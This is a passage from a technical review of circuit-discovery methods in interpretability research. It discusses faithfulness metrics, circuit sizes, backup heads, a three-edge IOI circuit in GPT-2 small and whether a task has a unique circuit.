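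The most recent result, Matryoshka attribution's leaderboard score of 5.6, is an average CPR. Arora and colleagues report that the method beat the runner-up by 46% to 343% on each combination of model and task. By the same arithmetic as before, its circuits must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than that of random edges.

Neither score shows whether a method has found the edges the model uses. MIB includes a separate test on InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic models with specified circuits. Plain EAP recovered those circuits slightly better than the input variant of EAP-IG (0.73 versus 0.71), although EAP-IG has an equal or lower CMD in most of the other comparisons. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses such models to examine whether a score can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research,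 warns that changing the ablation rule can reverse the ranking of methods.

### Small circuits barely affect the score

CPR and CMD weight each range of circuit sizes by the share of edges it spans, so the range from 0.1% to 1% of edges gets less than 1% of the weight and the range from 50% to 100% gets half. A measure of concentration should give the lower range more weight than the upper one.

Suppose a ranking has zero faithfulness below some circuit size and perfect faithfulness from that size on. The table shows its CMD on MIB's grid and its average gap on a logarithmic size axis.

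| Smallest size that works | Edges in GPT-2 small | CMD | Average gap on a log axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 325 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 0.034 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.074 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 16,246 | 0.349 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 0.749 | 0.95 |

A method that finds no working circuit with fewer than 1% of the edges worsens its circuit-model distance (CMD) by only about 0.01. EAP-IG's CMD of 0.03 on IOI could therefore come from a ranking that needs 1,625 edges before it works, or from one that keeps 96% of performance with 32 edges. CMD can't distinguish these cases, although they imply very different degrees of concentration.

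Vaidyanathan and colleagues report an example from a grammatical agreement task in Qwen3-1.7B. One ranking of attention heads recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. Another had zero faithfulness until the circuit included about 1% of the heads, and then overshot the full model. The second ranking scored better on both CPR (1.01 versus 0.94) and CMD (0.05 versus 0.06).

They therefore propose the circuit recognition score, which averages faithfulness over a logarithmic size axis and counts faithfulness above 1 as 1. The early ranking scores 0.76 on this measure and the other scores 0.59. Arora and colleagues' "compactness" score for Matryoshka attribution also uses a logarithmic axis, but replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the right answer scores higher than the corrupted prompt's answer.

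The cap in the circuit recognition score removes any penalty for overshooting, and the compactness score treats narrow and wide wins the same. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared component circuits on MIB, Matryoshka attribution beat JuntaLearner on CPR and on the circuit recognition score for faithfulness. But its average CMD was worse, at about 0.92 compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

A method can also be tuned to a particular score. When Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka attribution with circuit sizes sampled uniformly on a logarithmic scale rather than a linear one, small circuits came up more often in training. Compactness improved and CPR fell.

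### One comparison, five thresholds

Elimadi shows how much the choice of target can matter by comparing two versions of GPT-2 small, each trained on another billion tokens. The standard version was trained in the usual way, while the robust version was also trained against attacks, which are small changes to the token embeddings chosen to make its predictions worse. Both versions still got more than 99% of IOI prompts right.

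Elimadi ranked the edges of each model by absolute EAP-IG score and recorded the first size on a fixed grid that reached each target.

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model's circuit is about half as large as the robust model's at a faithfulness target of 70%, the same size at 85% and eight times as large at 95%. At 1,000 edges, the two circuits have similar faithfulness, 0.87 for the standard model and 0.91 for the robust one. But the standard model's faithfulness barely rises after that, reaching 0.89 at 2,000 edges and 0.90 at 4,000. With a 90% target, its circuit is therefore four times as large as the robust model's, although their faithfulness differs by only 0.04 at 1,000 edges.

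The coarse grid adds further uncertainty. A recorded size of 4,000 means only that the ranking first reached the target with more than 2,000 and at most 4,000 edges, so the true ratio at 90% could be anywhere from two to almost eight. Adding edges also doesn't always raise faithfulness. The robust model's faithfulness was 0.97 with 2,000 edges but 0.92 with 4,000, so only the smaller circuit meets the 95% target.

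The robust model's advantage at high targets seems real for this task. All four robust versions that passed Elimadi's checks needed at most 2,000 edges to reach 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on different text, the robust version needed 2,000 edges and the standard one needed 8,000. All these models started from GPT-2 small, and the two versions performed equally well only on IOI. On the greater-than task, the robust version also had the smaller circuit at 95%, but it performed worse. Because faithfulness compares each circuit with its own model, the smaller circuit there may only reflect weaker ability.

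The area under the curve gives the opposite result. On a logarithmic size axis, it was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. Perfect faithfulness at every size would give about 10.4. The standard model's lead comes entirely from circuits with 512 edges or fewer, none of which exceeded a faithfulness of 0.73. Many of the smallest had a faithfulness near −1, so they did worse than a model with every edge ablated. Elimadi suspects that ranking by absolute score included edges that work against the right answer. A logarithmic axis gives more weight to small circuits, including ones that don't work.

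Elimadi also measured concentration from scores alone, using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. On IOI, it took 276 features to account for 90% of the total absolute score in the robust model and 343 in the standard model. These were 23.1% of the features active on those prompts in the robust model and 21.3% in the standard model, so the robust model looks more concentrated by count but slightly less concentrated by share. At 85% faithfulness, the two models' circuits were the same size.

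## How few edges carry a task, and how much is lost without them

When researchers leave a model's weights unchanged, the circuits they find usually contain between 0.04% and 10% of its edges. These circuits are sufficient for their tasks, at least by the test each study used. Evidence that they are necessary is much rarer. Ablating a single edge of the full model hardly ever changes its answer, even if the edge belongs to a very small circuit.

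### Circuit sizes

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small and, unlike earlier researchers, tested each circuit on prompts they had not used to find it. On IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. Both methods were applied to the same model and task, so the whole reduction came from a better search.

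Their larger model, CodeLlama-13B, had to evaluate Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false" with words such as "and" and "not"). The prompt contained either an instruction or solved examples. The circuit for each kind of prompt matched the full model's performance with at most about 1,550 edges, fewer than the model's 1,642 components. The edges shared by the two circuits made up 62.7% of the smaller one and did better than chance by themselves. Each circuit also worked well on the other kind of prompt.

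Chen and colleagues report more recent figures for GPT-2 small, which they obtained by running several search methods repeatedly and averaging the results. *Induction Meets Biology* studies two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which read a protein as a sequence of amino acids. The task uses proteins in which a segment occurs twice, with some differences between the copies, and the model has to restore a hidden amino acid in one of them. The researchers ranked edges by absolute EAP-IG score and added them until the circuit reached a faithfulness of 85%, measured on the log probability of the correct amino acid.

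| Model and task | Search and ablation rule | Edges kept | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Edge Pruning (2024), interchange | about 1,100 | 3.4% | divergence of 0.20 to 0.25 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Edge Pruning (2026), interchange | 320 | about 1% | 98.7% accuracy |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | DiscoGP, zero | 987 | 3.0% | 99.95% accuracy |
| GPT-2 small, docstring | Edge Pruning (2026), interchange | 1,749 | about 5% | 99.8% accuracy |
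| GPT-2 small, docstring | DiscoGP, zero | 1,101 | 3.4% | 99.6% accuracy |
| GPT-2 small, "these eyes" or "these eye" | DiscoGP, zero | 489 | 1.5% | 96.7% accuracy |
| Pythia-160M, IOI | DiscoGP, zero | 2,303 | 7.1% | 80.1% accuracy |
| CodeLlama-13B, Boolean expressions | Edge Pruning (2024), interchange | at most 1,550 | 0.04% | matches the full model |
| ESM-3, protein repeats | EAP-IG, interchange | – | 5.2% | 85% faithfulness |
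| ESM-C, protein repeats | EAP-IG, interchange | – | 3.3% | 85% faithfulness |

Part of the variation comes from the training objective. Edge Pruning normally minimises the divergence from the full model's entire output. Chen and colleagues also used it to train circuits only to favour the right answer over the wrong one, which gave the 2026 figures in the table. With the usual objective, the IOI circuits had 499 edges instead of 320. The docstring circuits had 3,428 instead of 1,749 and were less accurate, at 88.3%. Favouring the right answer over the wrong one apparently takes fewer edges than matching all the model's probabilities.

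The ablation rule has a less consistent effect. On IOI, the circuits that work under zero ablation are three times as large as those that work under interchange ablation, which would make sense if they also have to supply what the prompts share. But on docstrings, the zero-ablation circuits are smaller. The search methods also differ, so the table can't separate their effects from those of the ablation rules.

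A small share of edges can also be a large number. In the 2024 results, CodeLlama-13B's share is 85 times smaller than GPT-2 small's, but the two circuits contain similar numbers of edges. ESM-3 has 48 layers with 24 heads each, so its graph has about 2.1 million edges if each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and about 0.7 million if each head has one input. Its 5.2% is therefore between 37,000 and 107,000 edges, far more than in CodeLlama-13B's circuit. The protein task may involve more of the model, but the choice of method may also explain part of the difference, because trained gates tend to find smaller circuits than a ranking by EAP-IG.

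### What the edges connect

A circuit with few edges can still involve most of a model's components. One IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found contained only 3.6% of GPT-2 small's edges but 68% of the graph's nodes. Two docstring circuits contained almost 90% of nodes.

*Induction Meets Biology* also describes circuits made of whole components in protein models, and MLP blocks are heavily over-represented in them. In ESM-3, these circuits contained on average 46 of the 48 MLP blocks but only 158 of the 1,152 attention heads. In ESM-C, they contained 34 of 36 blocks and 109 of 648 heads. The size of the units explains some of this difference, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, any of which could make the block worth keeping. When the researchers kept only about 3% of the neurons in each of ESM-3's selected blocks, the circuit retained most of its faithfulness. For ESM-C,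 the figure was about 7%.

The edges of ESM-3's circuit show a similar pattern. On a common scale, edges from MLP blocks to the output had the highest average score, 65.5. Edges to the output from induction heads, which copy the matching amino acid from the other segment, averaged 40.9. Edges from the input to heads that attend at a fixed distance averaged 24.7, and those from the input to MLP blocks averaged 11.8. No other type of connection averaged more than 9. These averages include only edges with positive scores that appeared consistently in the circuits, so they show which selected edges are strongest but don't describe the whole graph.

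In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, then used EAP to rank each fine-tuned model's edges by estimated importance. The EAP scores were concentrated in certain layers, which were generally not the layers that fine-tuning had changed most.

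Li and colleagues found that keeping the components connected by the 400 highest-ranked edges preserved at least 90% of performance in every model and task. This doesn't show that 400 edges are sufficient, because they kept the components rather than just those edges, and 400 edges could touch all 158 components of GPT-2 small. They also found that replacing the selected edges' values with corrupted ones in the otherwise intact model did substantially more damage than doing the same to an equal number of random edges, which is evidence that the set as a whole is necessary.

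### Most single edges have almost no effect

Ablating one edge usually does far less. Chen and colleagues' ACDC runs give an idea of how the effects are distributed. For IOI under interchange ablation, ACDC cut about 99% of GPT-2 small's edges. Each of these edges either had no route to the output by the time ACDC reached it or raised the divergence by less than the threshold when ablated. The threshold is under 1% of the divergence that guessing between the two names would give.

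Such small effects can still add up. Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores outside the hand-made IOI circuit had a spread of about 0.008. If 31,000 edges had independent effects of that size, their total would typically be about 1.4 in either direction, or roughly 40% of the model's mean logit difference. If most of the effects had the same sign, the total could be much larger. Removing all of these edges may therefore not be safe, even though most do almost nothing individually.

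Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, studied why a head depends on so few of the heads before it. When a head compares the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$, its attention score is

$$x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two residual streams and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The right-hand side uses the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, which splits the score into 64 terms, each with its own pair of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$. On IOI prompts, when a head gave most of its attention to one token, 20 or fewer of these terms usually accounted for the score. Often it was just two or three, while the rest roughly cancelled.

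An earlier head can therefore influence the score only by writing along the few directions in use. Most earlier heads wrote very little along them, but a few wrote a lot. Many heads seemed to contribute to the name movers 9.9 and 10.0 until the contributions were filtered to these directions, which made the S-inhibition head 8.6 stand out.

Franco and Crovella then removed only this small signal from individual edges. This typically changed the residual stream's length by less than 1% and generally left its cosine similarity to the original above 0.999, but it lowered the logit difference for almost all the edges they tested. Doubling the signal had the opposite effect. However, they tested only edges that their tracing had already picked out as important, and they traced only connections between attention heads, so their results don't cover the thousands of other edges.

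When they ablated two edges on parallel routes together, the damage was often close to the sum of the damage from ablating each edge alone. This was often not true of edges on the same route, because the first cut had already blocked the signal.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

An edge can have a near-zero effect because it carries nothing useful, or because other parts of the model make up for its loss. Suppose a component directly adds $d$ to the logit difference, and later components add an extra $r$ when it is missing. Ablating it then costs only

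$$\text{total loss} = d - r.$$

If $r$ is almost as large as $d$, an important component looks unimportant.

This happens with the name movers in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues first patched only the direct route from each head to the output, which prevented other heads from responding. The logit difference dropped sharply when they patched heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. But ablating all three heads entirely reduces the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup name movers take over.

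Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, can't have responded in this way. They are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and heads in one layer run in parallel, so their outputs stay the same when those name movers are removed. They could only gain influence through later steps, such as the rescaling in the final layer normalisation. The backups in layers 10 and 11 can respond to the missing signal itself.

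McGrath and colleagues described a similar phenomenon in 2023 and named it the hydra effect. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, ablating an important attention head or layer causes another component to take over its function.

Compensation affects edges differently depending on where they lead. An edge from a name mover to the output has no component after it, so ablating it shows its full direct effect. But ablating an edge into a name mover changes what that head writes, and later heads can respond to the change.

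Ablating edges in pairs helps distinguish redundant edges from edges that have no effect. If two edges can replace each other, ablating either one alone does little damage, but ablating both does a lot. Ablating a second edge on a single chain adds no further damage.

### A circuit of three edges

The smallest IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues report has just three edges, or 0.009% of those in GPT-2 small:

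$$\text{input} \to \text{MLP 0} \to \text{head 10.7} \to \text{output}.$$

To find the three-edge circuit, they took the edges common to many of the circuits that DiscoGP had found and kept those on a complete path from input to output. This left 11 edges, and with every other edge zeroed, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time. They then searched these 11 exhaustively for the smallest set that still worked, which had three edges and was right 86.7% of the time.

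This is surprising because head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. When Wang and colleagues patched its direct route to the output, the logit difference rose sharply, so in the full model this head lowers the right answer's score relative to the wrong one's.

The conditions of the test suggest how it can also produce the right answer. The middle edge enters only the head's value input, which determines what the head copies. The test zeroes everything that normally reaches its queries and keys, so these are identical at every position, and the head must spread its attention evenly over the whole prompt. Suppose the head lowers a name's logit by $c$ for each unit of attention it gives that name, with the same $c$ for both names. Its contribution to the logit difference is then

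$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = c\,(p_{\text{John}} - p_{\text{Mary}}),$$

where $p$ is the total attention on each name. The example sentence has 14 tokens, of which two are "John" and one is "Mary". With even attention, $p_{\text{John}} = 2/14$ and $p_{\text{Mary}} = 1/14$, so "Mary" comes out ahead by $c/14$. In effect, the circuit penalises each name for every time it occurs and chooses the one that occurs less often. Accuracy only requires the right name to be ahead, so even a small lead is enough.

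In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary", so $p_{\text{Mary}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{John}}$ and the same formula gives a negative contribution. Head 10.7 can therefore solve IOI alone and still reduce support for the right answer in the full model.

This explanation is an inference from the head's known behaviour, but its main assumption has some direct support. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after MLP 0 and passed it through the negative of head 10.7's value and output matrices, which is almost the route in the three-edge circuit. For the negative name movers, the original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The explanation also predicts that the circuit will fail when the head penalises the right name more than twice as strongly as the wrong one. Adding a second "Mary" earlier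 in the prompt would test the explanation, because it should remove the circuit's preference.

The larger circuits may use the same shortcut. When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from their IOI circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred DiscoGP from using these edges, it couldn't find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. So although about 1,000 edges are enough for IOI under zero ablation, those edges may not perform the task the way the full model does.

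### Cutting the three edges in the full model

Chen and colleagues also cut the three edges in the full model, with everything else left in place.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Input → MLP 0 and MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 31.3% |
| Input → MLP 0 and head 10.7 → output | 31.4% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7 and head 10.7 → output | 31.6% |
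| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude from the single cuts that none of the edges is indispensable. The results of cutting pairs are much harder to explain. The three edges form a chain, so cutting any one should already block the signal that passes through all of them. If the model can do without that signal, a second cut should make little difference, yet accuracy collapses. The pair results make the edges look like substitutes for one another, although they lie one after another on a single route.

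The third cut makes almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the cuts don't all do equal damage. Damage from the first cut might not show up in accuracy, which changes only when the wrong name overtakes the right one. If each cut lowered the logit difference by 2, for example, the first would take it from 3.5 to 1.5, with the right name still ahead, and the second would take it to −0.5. But the third should then lower it to −2.5 and push accuracy down much further.

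Another possibility is that the edges also carry signals outside the chain. When MLP 0 loses the embedding, it still receives the outputs of the 12 heads in layer 0. This may be why cutting that one edge is harmless, even though Wang and colleagues found that MLP 0 was the only MLP block whose complete removal badly damaged the task. Head 10.7 has 130 other edges into its value input and 38 other outgoing edges, so a second cut can block signals that the first did not.

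These side routes don't readily explain the numbers, though. In the last pair, once head 10.7 has lost its edge to the output, the edge from MLP 0 can affect the answer only through the head's 38 other outgoing edges. Cutting the MLP 0 edge alone also disturbs all of these routes, yet accuracy stays at 99.9%. The same disturbance would have to sharply reduce accuracy only when the head's direct contribution is missing, even though that contribution normally hurts the right answer. Similar coincidences would have to occur for the other two pairs, with all three accuracies ending within 0.3 points of one another. An error or some other difference in how the runs with several cuts were set up would explain the pattern more simply. Repeating the test with logit differences instead of accuracy would help settle the matter.

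The 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, and it means that the model without the three edges prefers the wrong name on more than two thirds of prompts. Chen and colleagues describe this model as close to chance, but guessing on 1,000 prompts, for instance, would give between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

To score 31%, the damaged model must favour the name that occurs twice, at least on some prompts. A model that always chose the first name, or always the second, would score 50%, because the right answer is the first name mentioned in half the prompts (ABBA) and the second in the other half (BABA). A tendency to repeat frequent words would lower the score this way if whatever normally counteracts it stopped working. The model would then still be using information about which name is repeated, but in the wrong direction.

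Chen and colleagues give another argument that the three edges aren't essential. They searched for separate circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts and found ones that worked well without any of the three, using less than 3.5% of the model's edges. But these circuits don't show that a circuit can do the whole IOI task without the three edges, because each separate task is easier. A circuit for ABBA prompts can always choose the first name, and one for BABA prompts can always choose the second. Only a mixture of the two prompt types requires detecting which name is repeated.

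### One attention edge or many

Two studies ablated attention edges, which carry information from one token position to another, and found very different degrees of concentration. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a changing state. The prompt lists a series of moves, and the model writes the state after each one. A single hidden bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, while the rest depends only on which moves have occurred.

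Shih and colleagues altered the model's internal record of this bit but left the written text unchanged. They then checked whether the next state followed from the altered bit or the original. Their score is the share of cases where it followed from the altered bit minus the share where it followed from the original.

The moves followed two sets of rules, each based on a mathematical group with eight elements. Under the quaternion rules, the model followed the altered bit 80% of the time, for a score of about 0.6. Blocking one attention edge in layer 22, from the current state to the position where the model produces the next one, cut the score by 94%, to about 0.04. The model then followed the altered bit and the original about equally often, as if it could no longer read the bit. Restoring the edge brought the effect back, and blocking a comparable edge for the other part of the state did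 not remove it.

Under the dihedral rules, which describe the symmetries of a square, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the score, but a route of four edges accounted for 68.7%. The two tasks used the same base model and look almost identical, so a small difference in what the model has to compute can determine whether one edge is critical. Both figures measure the model's response to an altered bit, which isn't quite the same as its accuracy on the task.

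Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token that the model uses to score the option. Khan, P and Shaik swapped the names between options so that they no longer matched the descriptions. On a sample of 320 such questions, a version of Laya they had trained further chose the option with the right name but the wrong description 67% of the time.

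Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16%. Accuracy on questions with the original names stayed at 90%, so these attention edges are necessary for the shortcut but not for the task. Blocking the markers' attention to the question or to the other options had no such effect.

Ablating any single head had a much smaller effect, at most 8.8 percentage points, and the ten largest effects made up only 29% of the sum across all heads. Attention weights didn't predict which heads mattered. Layers in which the markers attended more to the names tended to have larger effects (a rank correlation of 0.73), but across heads the correlation was 0.01.

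Whether the shortcut counts as concentrated therefore depends on the unit used to measure it. Four neighbouring layers and one type of attention edge account for most of it, but the effect is spread over dozens of the 64 heads in those layers. Before the experiment, Khan and colleagues predicted that only a few heads would be responsible.

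## Whether a task has only one small circuit

Finding a small set of edges that is enough for a task locates the task in the model only if no other small set would also be enough. If two separate sets of 1,000 edges can each perform IOI, neither is the location of the task, although each has only 3% of GPT-2 small's edges. Researchers nevertheless often treat a small circuit as the task's location because its edges are enough to perform the task.

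Chen and colleagues call this premise the functional anisotropy hypothesis and argue that much circuit research relies on it without stating it. For example, benchmarks with known circuits score a method by how closely it recovers one specified circuit. A single search can't test the premise, because it returns one circuit whether or not others exist.

### Penalising overlap

To look for alternatives, Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP repeatedly with an extra term in its loss:

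$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ contains the edges of circuits already found, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability that the gate on edge $e$ opens. DiscoGP's sparsity term has the same form but covers every edge, so the new term adds a further penalty on reused edges. The search can still select a reused edge if it matters enough for the task.

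On IOI, this produced two circuits that were right every time with all other edges zeroed.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 (3.6%) | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 (4.0%) | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either one, an overlap of 4.1%. All overlaps here are calculated this way. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would overlap by about 1.9%. On docstrings and several grammatical agreement tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

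The 4.1% overlap is the lowest of any IOI pair the search produced. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different starting values overlapped by 18.5%. The nodes of circuits A and B overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of nodes of the same sizes, so the two circuits differ mainly in how they connect the nodes.

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. The IOI circuits averaged 2.9% of the edges and 99.6% accuracy, but of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The penalty explains little of this disagreement, since 20 runs without it shared only 20 edges.

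Appearing in all 20 circuits is a strict requirement. An edge with a 90% chance of being included in each run would meet it only 12% of the time. Together, the circuits contain 7,382 distinct edges, far fewer than the roughly 14,300 that random circuits of this size would cover. More than three quarters of the graph's edges never appeared in any circuit, so the searches repeatedly chose different edges from the same part of the graph.

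### Eleven edges in common

The 11 common edges appear to be the same 11 that contain the three-edge IOI circuit and produce the right name more than 90% of the time by themselves. If so, the 20 circuits share a core that can do most of the task. The low overlap comes from the other 900 or so edges in each circuit, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix may be partly noise.

The model's accuracy after removing each circuit supports the same conclusion. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to about chance. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are essential, or the remaining 30,000 edges stop B from working. In both cases, B can't do the task when A is removed, so the two are not independent ways of doing it within the full model.

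Chen and colleagues also argue that their alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active when the model runs normally. But they tested each circuit with all other edges zeroed, so the test doesn't show that the intact model uses that circuit.

### What the circuit has to reproduce

Other search methods also give different circuits on different runs. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC by changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer, and from EAP by changing only the names in the IOI prompts. The more edges they kept, the less the EAP circuits overlapped. Edge Pruning gave different circuits from different random seeds, both with its usual objective and with the one that only favours the right name over the wrong one.

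| Search for IOI circuits | Average edges | Edges in every run | As a share of the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 353 | 174 | 49% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
| Edge Pruning, whole distribution | 499 | 226 | 45% |
| Edge Pruning, right name over wrong | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| DiscoGP, no overlap penalty | 987 | 20 | 2% |
| DiscoGP, overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 1% |

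The number of edges common to all runs cannot rise as runs are added, so comparisons within one method are safer than comparisons between methods. Within ACDC, zero ablation made the circuits much less consistent. Changing the objective had a similar effect within Edge Pruning. The lowest overlap between any two runs was 0.34 when the circuit had to match the whole distribution and 0.06 when it only had to favour the right name. On docstrings, the figures were 0.34 and 0.11.

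A defender of circuit discovery can therefore reply that much of the non-uniqueness comes from using too weak a criterion for a circuit. Many mechanisms can rank one name above another, but fewer can also reproduce the model's probabilities for every other word. Chen and colleagues argue instead that matching the whole distribution makes the search keep edges that have little to do with IOI, so the circuits look more stable than the task's mechanism is.

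Both explanations are plausible, and the overlap figures don't show which is right. But if the aim is to explain what the model does on these prompts, its full output is the better target, because a circuit that only ranks two names may use a method the model doesn't. Even then, an overlap of 0.34 means that two circuits of equal size share only about half their edges.

### A theorem about many circuits

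Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits should be expected. It treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the output:

$$z^C(x) \approx b(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x),$$

where $z^C(x)$ is the output of circuit $C$ on prompt $x$, $b(x)$ is a starting point that is the same for all circuits, and $J_e(x)$ is the contribution of edge $e$. The argument then has three steps.

1. Take all circuits with $s$ edges and list each one's summed contributions over the whole set of prompts. This gives $D$ numbers per circuit, one for each prompt and output score.
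2. Divide the range of each number into intervals of width $\delta$. If no single contribution exceeds $B$, there are at most $K = (\lceil 2sB/\delta \rceil + 1)^D$ possible combinations of intervals, or cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, so their outputs are nearly equal. If there are enough circuits per cell, two of them must also have low overlap.
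3. Suppose the full model's top answer leads every other answer by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt. A circuit whose scores all stay within less than $\gamma/2$ of the full model's must give the same answer.

The first weakness is that the sum has to remain accurate when a circuit drops about 97% of the edges. EAP uses the same kind of linear estimate for one edge at a time, and on docstrings it agreed only weakly with exact ablation. The proof also leaves out layer normalisation and assumes that the MLP blocks stay in a fixed linear regime, although GPT-2's activation function is a smooth curve.

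Showing that two circuits are faithful is harder than showing that they match. Counting establishes only that they match, and matching circuits could give the same wrong answer. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues assume in their theorem that every circuit under consideration is faithful, meaning that its scores are close to the full model's.

The margin condition is also hard to meet. On IOI, GPT-2 small gives the right name a logit about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's on average, but the proof requires a minimum lead on every prompt and over every other word in the vocabulary. The right name gets only about half the probability on average, so its lead over some other word is probably small on many prompts. The experiments use an easier test that compares only the two names.

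The counting condition fails at realistic sizes too. For circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and a maximum overlap of 4.1%, the proof would guarantee a matching pair only if there were fewer than about $4 \times 10^{13}$ cells. Even with two intervals per number, $D$ could be at most 45, enough for one logit difference on each of 45 prompts. The actual proof counts each component's output as a single edge, which leaves only 156 edges and far fewer circuits.

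None of this affects the circuits that the searches found. The intuition behind the proof may also be right, since a loose requirement leaves room for many combinations of edges. That intuition fits the Edge Pruning result, where a stricter objective made the circuits more alike. But the theorem doesn't show that a trained language model must have many faithful circuits with low overlap.

### Copying common and rare words

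Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits that differed from one another, but they drew a different conclusion. Their 75 copying circuits came from three runs for each combination of model and word set. Four of the five word sets covered different ranges of word frequency in the training data, and the fifth drew words in proportion to their frequency. The researchers matched word lengths across the sets, so the task stayed the same and mainly word frequency changed.

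| Model | Overlap, same word set | Overlap, different word sets | Accuracy on own words | Accuracy on other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits found for one word set worked almost as well on other words as on their own, but circuits for different sets overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated runs on the same set, which could look like specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". Edges that appeared for only one word set could not do the task alone, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs.

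The edges chosen for all five word sets are also much less accurate on their own than the full circuits. But in the four larger models, the edges chosen for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. So most of the circuits share a working core, even though few edges belong to all five.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that adding one word set's specific edges to the strict core helps on other words almost as much as on the set's own words. But in all five models, the gain on the set's own words equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuits. This suggests that they added every edge in the set's circuit outside the core, including edges found for two, three or four word sets. If so, the test is another comparison of full circuits and gives little evidence about the edges unique to one set.

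In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains most of the difference. The asymmetry did not appear in a subject–verb agreement task, although the circuits there also differed in structure and transferred broadly.

To check that their method could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two behaviours used different components, the method detected differences in both circuit structure and function. The negative result for word frequency is therefore unlikely to be due to a general inability to detect specialisation, though the tests could have missed differences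 of about one or two percentage points.

### Many mechanisms or many drawings of one?

Both studies report that a search can return many different circuits for one task. They disagree about whether different circuits mean different mechanisms, and they investigated this under very different conditions.

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Removed edges carry | Zeros | Values from a corrupted prompt |
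| Circuit has to | Give the right answer alone, with the rest failing | Stay close to the full output distribution |
| Search | Penalised for reusing edges | Run normally |
| Common edges | Those in all 20 circuits | Those found for at least three of five word sets |
| Evidence about mechanism | Edge overlap and accuracy | Edge overlap and transfer to other words |

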